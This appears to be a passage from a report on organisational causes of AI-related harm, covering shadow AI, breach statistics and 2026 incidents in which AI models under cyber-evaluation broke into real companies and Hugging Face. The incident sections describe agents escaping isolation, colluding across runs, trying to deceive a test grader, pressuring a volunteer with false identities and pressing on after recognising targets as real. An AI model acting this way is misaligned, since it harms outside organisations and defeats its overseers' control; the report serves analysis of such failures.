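The inventory matters because an organisation cannot limit, monitor or disconnect a tool it does not know about. A useful entry would record who uses the tool, what data they put into it and which accounts it can access. At Vercel, such an entry would have shown that an employee had given Context.ai broad access to a work account, before attackers used that access. In IBM's 2026 survey of organisations that had had a data breach, 68% had no governance for managing AI or detecting shadow AI, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace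 AI* (2026).

Approval fails when nobody has the authority to grant it, or when it takes so long that staff stop asking. Suppose a clerk at the furniture retailer wants a chatbot to summarise complaints. If IT sends her to legal and legal sends her back, she may open a free chatbot and paste in the complaints, along with the customers' names.

The retailer could ban all unapproved tools, but the clerk would still have the same pile of complaints and could use a chatbot on her own phone. Suppose that 60 employees use unapproved chatbots and the company can see 50 of them in its network records. After a ban, 20 people stop, 30 continue on their own phones and ten continue at their desks. The company now sees only ten users, so use appears to have fallen by 80% when it has actually fallen by a third. The company can also no longer see what the 30 people on their phones are sending out.

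A ban also discourages staff from reporting mistakes. A clerk who realises she has pasted a customer's bank details into a chatbot can warn the company only by admitting she broke the rule. If she says nothing, the company cannot warn the customer or ask the chatbot's provider to delete the details.

A ban may work well on a site where staff cannot carry phones, and the retailer's ban did persuade 20 people to stop. Bans work less well where the tool saves people hours of work and the company offers no approved alternative.

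### Is a bad decision a vulnerability?

Some specialists would agree that all these decisions were bad but object to calling them vulnerabilities. In the narrow technical sense, a vulnerability has a location, such as a particular version of a program, and a fix that someone else can check, but "poor leadership" has neither. If every bad decision counts as one, every organisation has vulnerabilities, and we can no longer use the word to tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

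The word "vulnerability" can also obscure responsibility, because people associate it with accidental faults. Meta's staff approved a written rule, and calling that rule a vulnerability might make it sound like something that happened to the company.

Those who favour the broader use reply that attackers can exploit a predictable gap in authority much as they exploit an open port. If a company requires a second signature on payments above $10,000, a fraudster who learns of the limit can send invoices for $9,900. The accounting software works correctly and the clerks follow the rule, but the fraud keeps working until a manager changes the limit. A thief who knows that nobody at the furniture retailer is authorised to switch off its agent at weekends can start on Friday evening and expect to have until at least Monday.

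Publications differ in how they use the word "vulnerability". The US government's definition covers security procedures and internal controls, so it clearly includes the payment limit. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes vulnerabilities as technical problems, such as a model's sensitivity to manipulated inputs. But it extends the word "security" to failures to assign responsibility or comply with the law, while explaining that this is not meant to equate ethics with conventional cybersecurity.

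People would disagree much less about when a bad management decision is a vulnerability if they counted it as one only when someone can say in advance what would trigger the harm and which specific change would prevent it.

| Decision or condition | What could trigger the harm | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's use of one operator per car | The operator looks away in ordinary traffic | Restore the second operator |
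| Meta's rule on conversations with children | A child uses the chatbot | Delete the rule and retrain models that learned from it |
| OpenAI's 2025 threshold for calling the police | A user plans violence but doesn't reveal when | Stop requiring evidence that an attack is imminent |
| Uber's "inadequate safety culture" | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The first three rows meet this condition, and an outsider who knew of the decision could have predicted the problem. The last row does not, although the NTSB had good grounds for its criticism. "Safety culture" summarises particular failings, such as the unwatched recordings and the missing safety plan, which can each be assessed separately. The objection to stretching the word "vulnerability" is therefore sound for broad judgements about a company, but weak for a specific rule, limit or gap in authority.

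Calling a management decision a vulnerability need not excuse the people who made it. Security teams call an open database a vulnerability and still ask who left it open. Meta's list of approvers helps identify who was responsible for its chatbot rules.

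## How did several weaknesses combine in the cyber-evaluation break-ins of 2026?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had meant the models to attack only simulated targets. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the fullest accounts, and in both cases several weaknesses combined to cause the harm.

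Cyber evaluations help a developer choose safeguards for a model before release. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The isolation of the test environment then becomes the main protection for people outside the test.

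### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each at a different organisation, the earliest in April. All six took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

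Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the machines were online until its review. The models needed only basic techniques to break in, because the organisations had faults such as weak passwords.

| Runs | Model | What the model reached | What it did when the target appeared real |
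|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including a live database | Its written reasoning recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it continued |
| One | Claude Mythos 5 | A security company that had run a harmful package the model published on PyPI | It reasoned that the internet was simulated, and continued |
| One | An unreleased research model | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | It concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

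The clash of names explains only four of the six runs. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the exercise, and their usual background check missed a little-known website with the same name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight". The mistake would have been harmless on a machine without internet access. The open connection also led to two other break-ins unrelated to the name.

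The prompt made a real target harder to recognise because it had ruled out the possibility that anything was real, and exercises of this kind often include realistic details. It also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Its statement that there was no internet access became misleading as soon as someone left a connection open. An instruction not to attack anything outside a listed network would have been valid whether or not the machine was online.

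Nobody verified the isolation before the tests began or watched the transcripts in real time. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. A random sample of one transcript in ten would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six. The first two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

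Irregular argues that such runs are hard to spot because hacking is expected in these tests, so ordinary monitoring software flags much of what the model is supposed to do. The break-ins also tended to come late, often after hundreds of steps. This is a reasonable explanation for missing the break-ins in the transcripts, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked whether the machines were online, which a tester can do before the model starts.

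The two companies' accounts differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular says the issue originated in a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Anthropic's description is more detailed, and Irregular also writes that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls. The open connection therefore probably affected more than one scenario.

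### How rare were the break-ins?

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one affected run in 10,000 would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. A developer that tests on this scale could therefore expect a break-in sooner or later, even though almost every run goes as planned.

But the six runs were not independent, because four of them used the same scenario, with the same unlucky name and the same open connection. If those four count as one event, there were three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs falls to about 19%.

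An average over all the runs also hides large differences between tests. If 1,000 of the runs had used the scenario with the clashing name, the break-in rate in that scenario would have been one in 250, and another 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one break-in. On a properly isolated machine, 1,000 runs might have produced none. Running fewer tests would therefore have reduced the risk much less than closing the connection.

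### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such behaviour far more often. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

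AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would work under conditions like a real attacker's. AISI's rate of one run in 12 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because AISI counted attempted break-ins and Anthropic counted successful ones. Still, it suggests that an average from mostly isolated tests poorly predicts what a model will do with open internet access.

The institute had its own organisational weaknesses. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran, but its security team noticed unusual data transfers. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

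### One testing firm, three developers

The fault at Irregular affected other customers besides Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and that one had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar case two days later. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular said it involved the "exact same evaluation". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta's model had also attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one.

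Three developers relied on the same evaluator, Irregular, so one badly chosen name and one open connection exposed outsiders to models from all three. Risk is concentrated in the same way when many firms use one inference provider. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI companies trust to evaluate their newest systems. That trust may have made each customer less likely to check the isolation for itself.

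Irregular also worked to short deadlines, typically 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that could involve thousands of simulations across several models. Neither its account nor Anthropic's establishes that haste caused the error. But a new website can appear at any time, so a name that was safe when engineers designed a test may not be safe when they run it again. A short deadline leaves them little time to repeat the check.

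ComplexDiscovery warns against treating all the developers' incidents that summer as one repeated failure. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, fetched test answers from the software-hosting site GitHub because testers had allowed access to too many sites. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, took place inside OpenAI's own research systems, and Irregular had no part in it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

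In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but the models exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software to get out. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and copied private code.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic grader worked so that they could deceive it.

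#### The missed decisions

OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. The company had several chances to intervene before the attack.

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
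| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed exposed credentials |
| 7 July | The known faults appeared to be fixed | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations |
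| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, then attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack to its own agents |

The advice on 27 June is easier to understand because the alert came from a hacking test, so responders had reason to expect suspicious activity. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had been harmless. But the responders had also discovered that agents were using an internal service to pass messages, which the test did not call for.

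Eight days later, the leaders handling the July incident either had not heard of that discovery or did not understand its importance. They treated the damaged service as a security problem and closed the routes they knew about. The agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for ways around obstacles, and they were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

Restarting on 7 July was a worse decision than continuing on 27 June, because by 7 July OpenAI knew that someone had gained administrator-level control of a service, and it had linked activity there to the test. A rule against restarting until someone had explained the agents' behaviour would have been feasible and would at least have delayed the attack. It might also have prevented the attack, depending on how OpenAI responded to the explanation.

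OpenAI judged its response slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The security advisory firm IANS takes the harsher view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the public account of who knew what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

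#### Shared credentials and unsolved tasks

OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The shared credential let agents that were supposed to work separately leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. Removing it in early July closed that channel, but agents soon found another way to exchange messages through the same service.

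The test also gave agents a strong reason to look for help. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents also spent more effort on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to find and join the exchange.

Because the agents exchanged messages, their failures were far from independent. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and agents that were initially reluctant sometimes gave in to requests from others. One agent recognised in its reasoning that the planned attack was unauthorised, and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission.

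#### Who could stop the test?

OpenAI's report says that on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that the run could continue, but does not name anyone who had the final decision. OpenAI was able to stop the test, as it did soon after the alert on 19 July, but it lacked a clear rule about which signs required a stop and who had to order one. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

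The invented retailer had a simpler version of this problem, since its support manager did not know whether she could switch off the agent. At OpenAI, someone with the authority to stop the test would also have needed information that was split among the team that noticed the signs in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July.

### Which family does each factor belong to?

The table sorts the factors in both cases by what would have to change to remove them.

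| Case | Factor | Family | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Safety rested largely on one barrier, the isolation of the test machines | Design | Add barriers that work independently |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Test machines were online | Configuration | Close the connection |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets | Configuration | Rewrite the prompt |
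| Anthropic and Irregular | Nobody verified the isolation | Operation | Check the connection before each test |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Nobody watched transcripts in real time | Operation | Monitor tests as they run |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The fictional target had a real company's name | Operation for Irregular, dependency for its customers | Repeat the name check before each use |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The companies had different understandings of the test set-up | Governance | Agree who must confirm the isolation |
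| Anthropic and Irregular | Several developers relied on the same firm's tests | Dependency | Require separate proof of isolation, or use other testers |
| OpenAI | Agents meant to work alone could reach the same internal service | Design | Separate what each agent can reach |
| OpenAI | Many jobs used one credential | Configuration | Issue separate, limited credentials |
| OpenAI | The test included tasks that no model had solved | Operation | Confirm that each task has a solution |
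| OpenAI | Monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Operation | Extend the monitoring |
| OpenAI | Warning signs did not reach the leaders responsible | Governance | Require staff to report such signs to a named person |
| OpenAI | Authority to stop or restart a run was unclear | Governance | Assign that authority |
| OpenAI | Another company's software had unknown flaws | Dependency | Obtain corrected software, or replace it |
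| Both | Training had left models willing to cross boundaries to finish a task | Operation | Change the training |

Some of these classifications depend on details that only the companies know. The shared credential counts as a configuration weakness because OpenAI could remove it within two days. If the service could not have supported separate credentials, it would have been a design weakness. The unsolved tasks came from a test that outsiders created, but OpenAI could have left them out without waiting for a new version.

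### Was the models' behaviour the main cause?

Some researchers think the companies' organisational failures matter less than the models' tendency to attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A model that stopped when it reached a real company would have done little damage in any of these tests, however badly people had set them up.

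The agents' written reasoning supports this view. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the exchange at that stage quickly joined in, while a few refused. AISI's incident is stronger evidence, because the open connection was deliberate and some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

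Both companies partly accept the argument. OpenAI lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Anthropic wrote on 30 July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, it named two alignment failures alongside the operational one: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

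The same models behaved very differently when OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. In these preliminary experiments, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe, but the experiments are still useful evidence that the test conditions affected how the models behaved.

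Anthropic's comparison between its own models is much weaker. Its newest model was the only one to stop after recognising a real target, which might mean newer models behave better. But this happened in a single run, in a different scenario from the other incidents, and only after the model had broken in.

The break-ins depended on both the model and the organisation, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. It is more useful to compare the changes that people could have made in time. At Irregular, a simple check before the tests began would have found the open connection, and closing it would have prevented all six of Anthropic's break-ins, whatever the models were inclined to do. Nobody could have produced a reliably cautious model so quickly, so the organisational explanation is stronger in that case.

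The models' behaviour explains more of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they found a way around the barriers and did so again after the repairs, so closing one connection would not have been enough. OpenAI could still have stopped the test, but only once someone understood what the agents were doing.

The two explanations also overlap, because the behaviour came partly from training that the companies controlled. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for cheating during training and cheated more as training went on. Anthropic suspects that its faulty training environments contributed to its incidents. Irregular maintains that its case shows nothing notable about any particular model, but it left the connection open, so it might be expected to focus on the set-up. It believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents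 today, but accepts that this may change as models improve.

### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint accuses the company of developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of these escapes public.

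Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An earlier incident partly supports him. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in a separate training run used other people's exposed credentials at Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two events. It is also unclear whether the team that noticed unauthorised internet access that month knew that agents had used it this way.

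OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company cites its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta show that the problem is common, but that does not rebut the complaint about OpenAI's own decisions or public statements.

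California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, those penalties would total $400,000. Unless the court counts violations much more broadly, the orders and any surrender of profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

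In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The Commission reportedly plans to open formal proceedings as early as December. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Any fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

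The Commission may have to establish that the EU's AI Act applies to these tests before it can fine anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. The models were being tested in restricted configurations, and the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release.

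## How much harm can be traced to these weaknesses?

The total harm from these weaknesses is unknown. Surveys show how many organisations with a data breach also had trouble with their AI systems, and public databases hold thousands of reported AI failures. Neither shows how much harm fixing a particular weakness would have prevented.

### IBM's study of breached organisations

The most detailed figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the research, analysed the results and published them. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. This is a reason to look closely at how the figures are worded, though it doesn't make them wrong.

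| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a security incident in an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Organisations with a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Organisations with no AI policy, or only an unfinished one | 63% | 68% |
| Organisations without proper AI access controls, among those with an AI incident | 97% | 92% |

Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% does not apply to organisations in general. For example, if one organisation in ten suffered a breach in a given year, and 21% of those breaches involved an AI incident, about 2% of all organisations would have an AI incident of this kind that year.

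Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for these percentages. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which used the same approach, reports that the researchers believed their sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part were different. The answers also come from people describing their own employer's failures, in interviews that nobody outside the study can check.

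### Did AI incidents become more common?

The share of organisations with an AI incident rose by eight percentage points in a year. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between two random samples of 600, but Ponemon did not sample randomly and recruited different organisations each year.

Some of the rise may also reflect better detection. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach, according to IBM (2025). If all of them had, which is an extreme assumption, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, the same as in 2026. This uncertainty cannot fully explain the rise in shadow AI incidents. Only 11% of organisations were unsure about those in 2025, and counting them all would bring that year's figure to 31%, well below the later 43%.

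Growing use of AI is a likelier explanation for the shadow AI figure. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the American telecoms company, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The share of regular users tripled, while the share of organisations with a shadow AI incident in IBM's study roughly doubled. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different organisations, but it suggests that employees may be using AI more often without each use having become more dangerous.

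The 43% also includes incidents with limited effects. ComplexDiscovery reports that 49% of shadow AI incidents led to the loss or compromise of data. That amounts to about 21% of the organisations in the study.

The combined 68% is less bleak than it looks because it includes the 33% of organisations that were still drafting an AI policy, up from 22%. The share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%, but the share with a finished policy also fell, from 37% to 32%. Since the samples differ, these changes don't mean that any particular organisation abandoned its policy.

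A policy may also go unenforced. In 2025, 34% of the organisations with a finished policy regularly audited their systems for unapproved AI, or about 13% of the whole sample. Most of the others therefore estimated their shadow AI incidents without regularly searching for unapproved tools, and some may have missed incidents.

### Do missing access controls cause AI incidents?

The 92% figure means little unless we know how common proper access controls are. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, which is a possible comparison. If both figures measure the same thing, the 602 organisations divide roughly as follows.

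| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Without access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, 116 of the 361 organisations without controls (about 32%) had an AI incident, compared with 10 of the 241 with controls (about 4%). AI incidents were therefore almost eight times as common among organisations without controls.

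But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, which ComplexDiscovery describes as role-based access (rights that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The 40% had access controls of some kind. An organisation that protects its model with only a weak password might therefore be counted in both figures. IBM's 2025 press release blurred this difference by saying in its headline that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls, and in its text that they had no controls in place.

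The gap shrinks quickly if fewer than 40% of organisations had proper controls.

| Assumed share of all organisations with proper controls | AI incident rate without them | AI incident rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 4% |
| 20% | 24% | 8% |
| 8% | 21% | 21% |

In the last row, 92% of all organisations lack proper controls, the same share as among those with an AI incident, so the controls would make no visible difference. The eightfold gap is therefore close to the largest these figures can support.

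Even a real gap would not show that missing controls caused the incidents. The sample excludes organisations that had no breach, which can create a gap where none exists. Suppose controls have no effect, and 20 of 1,000 organisations with controls suffer an AI breach, as do 20 of 1,000 without them. The organisations with controls are mostly large ones that attract more attackers, and another 180 of them suffer some other kind of breach, compared with another 80 of those without controls. A study of breached organisations would find an AI incident at 20 of the 200 with controls (10%) and 20 of the 100 without them (20%).

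This effect alone probably does not explain an eightfold gap, because other breaches would have to be about 11 times as common among organisations with controls. It could also work in the opposite direction, because organisations that neglect AI controls may neglect the rest of their security. Their many other breaches would then make AI incidents look less common at those organisations.

Hindsight may also contribute to the gap, because people asked about their controls after an intrusion are likely to call them inadequate simply because someone got in. If controls made no difference and 40% of organisations had them, about 50 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident would have had controls, but the reconstruction shows only ten. Hindsight could explain the whole difference only if about 40 of those 50 had called their controls inadequate after the incident. Some may well have done so,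 but that many seems unlikely.

Organisations with good AI controls may also have more security staff, who prevent incidents in other ways, and this would make the controls look more effective than they are. But organisations that run no AI systems have no AI controls and cannot have an incident in their own models. Including them lowers the incident rate for the group without controls, which hides part of any benefit from the controls.

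The study behind IBM's 2025 release included only breached organisations, so it cannot establish the release's claim that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". A better study would check the controls at a large group of organisations before any breach and then count their incidents over the following year.

Individual cases provide better evidence that access controls matter. At Moltbook, for example, adding the missing access rules shut strangers out. Such cases show how the weakness works, but we can't use them to estimate how many incidents better controls would prevent across the economy.

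### Which weaknesses were behind the incidents?

The two most common causes of AI incidents in IBM's 2026 study were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (also 27%) (IBM (2026)). The misconfigurations count as configuration weaknesses. Many of the compromises probably involved dependency weaknesses, though some may have come from the organisation's own coding errors.

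These percentages cannot be added together, because one incident may have several causes. In 2025 IBM let organisations name more than one cause. If it did so again, the share of incidents with at least one of the two causes was between 27% and 54%. The number of cases behind each percentage is also small, since 27% of 126 organisations is only 34.

IBM concludes that many AI breaches came from structural weaknesses rather than flaws in a particular model. The figures support "many", but also allow for many other causes. In 2025, 24% of the organisations with an AI incident reported model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. Another 17% reported prompt injection, which is partly a design weakness. IBM's distinction between models and their surroundings therefore differs from the distinction between coding errors and the five families of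 weakness.

Model inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive types of AI incident in 2026, averaging $6.07 million and $5.89 million respectively. But attacks on models did not always cost more than weaknesses around them. ComplexDiscovery puts the average at $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations, $4.94 million for malicious models and $4.37 million for compromised connections. This ranking is fragile because each type involves few organisations. In a group of 34, adding $17 million to one organisation's loss would raise the average by $0.5 million.

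### What the losses add up to

According to Joos, breaches that involved AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for those that did not. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If these two groups make up the whole sample, about 46% of the breaches must have involved AI, because only that share produces the overall average:

0.46 × $5.33 million + 0.54 × $4.70 million ≈ $4.99 million.

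This category is therefore much broader than the 21% of organisations that had an incident in their own AI models or applications. It may include shadow AI, and perhaps attackers' use of AI, which is not a weakness in the victim's systems.

The share of the losses due to AI depends on what would have happened without it. If the same breaches would have occurred anyway at the lower cost, AI added $0.29 million to the cost of the average breach, or about 6% of the total. If none of the breaches that involved AI would have happened without it, AI accounts for their entire cost, or about 49% of the total. We can't tell from IBM's data which case is right, and most real breaches probably fall between them.

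In 2025, breaches that involved an incident in an AI model cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the $4.44 million average for all breaches, so these figures don't show that attacks on AI systems are unusually expensive.

These amounts are losses to the organisation, such as the cost of investigators, notices to customers, fines and lost business. Ponemon estimated them from interviews, not from the organisations' accounts. A customer's loss from identity theft counts only if the organisation pays for it. The amounts also exclude harm that involved no data breach, such as the death in Tempe and the impulsive advice GPT-4o gave users.

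Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The 2025 edition covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. Under the same limits, the theft of 149,346 Uber drivers' licence records would have been too large to include.

### Suppliers and slow repairs

Verizon's study, which is much larger than IBM's, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost 100 contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches. The figure was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

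The 48% covers suppliers of every kind, so it does not measure harm from AI suppliers alone. Security Management reports that, according to Verizon's lead author, it also includes vulnerabilities in software that the victim bought. If a fix was available and the victim failed to install it, the weakness would be operational under the sorting test, but Verizon counts the breach as involving a third party.

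Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of breaches and third-party involvement in 48%. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of breaches must have involved both. The percentages show how often each factor was present, not how much it contributed.

Coding flaws also matter. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, excluding those that began with an error or an insider's misuse. Stolen or guessed credentials accounted for 13%. But the way organisations handle known flaws is part of the problem. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government listed as already under attack, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

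Settings can take even longer to fix. Verizon examined third parties' cloud accounts and found that half of the problems with multifactor authentication were resolved within a month, but resolving half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Changing a setting can be quick, so much of this delay probably comes from noticing the problem and getting someone to act.

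Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the attacks on LiteLLM, Vercel and Fireworks AI, and IBM's data end in February 2026. Neither study therefore covers the supplier breaches and cyber-evaluation break-ins of spring 2026 and later.

### Incident databases

Public databases include harms that breach studies miss, such as discrimination, bad medical advice and dangerous chatbot conversations. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and similar collections to 29 groups of vulnerabilities in seven domains. The groups range from faulty inputs and model behaviour to legal compliance and harm after release. *CORTEX* scores each vulnerability by likelihood and impact, then adjusts the score for factors such as governance and the setting in which the system operates.

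The mapping shows that reported failures have many causes outside the model. It cannot show how likely each cause is to produce harm, because that depends on how many systems are in use. Suppose a database contains 60 incidents involving chatbots and 20 involving hiring tools. If companies run a million chatbots and 10,000 hiring tools, the incident rate is about 33 times as high for hiring tools, at 200 per 100,000 compared with six per 100,000 for chatbots.

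In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues gathered a larger and newer collection of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies. Several databases may list the same event, so the number of separate events may be lower. The difference between this total and CORTEX's 1,200 incidents does not measure growth in harm, because the two studies drew on different collections.

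Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations and others responded to AI failures. They used a language model to extract the responses from one news article per database entry, and classified 6,893 entries. They started with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk but had to add four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries included at least one response from the new categories.

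Denial matters for safety because it can delay information that regulators and the public need in order to act. Popchanovska and colleagues compare it to friction in the feedback loops of Leveson's accident model. They recorded only what the articles reported and did not check whether companies made promised repairs or whether the repairs worked, so their figures cannot show which responses reduced harm.

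### Harm that nobody counts

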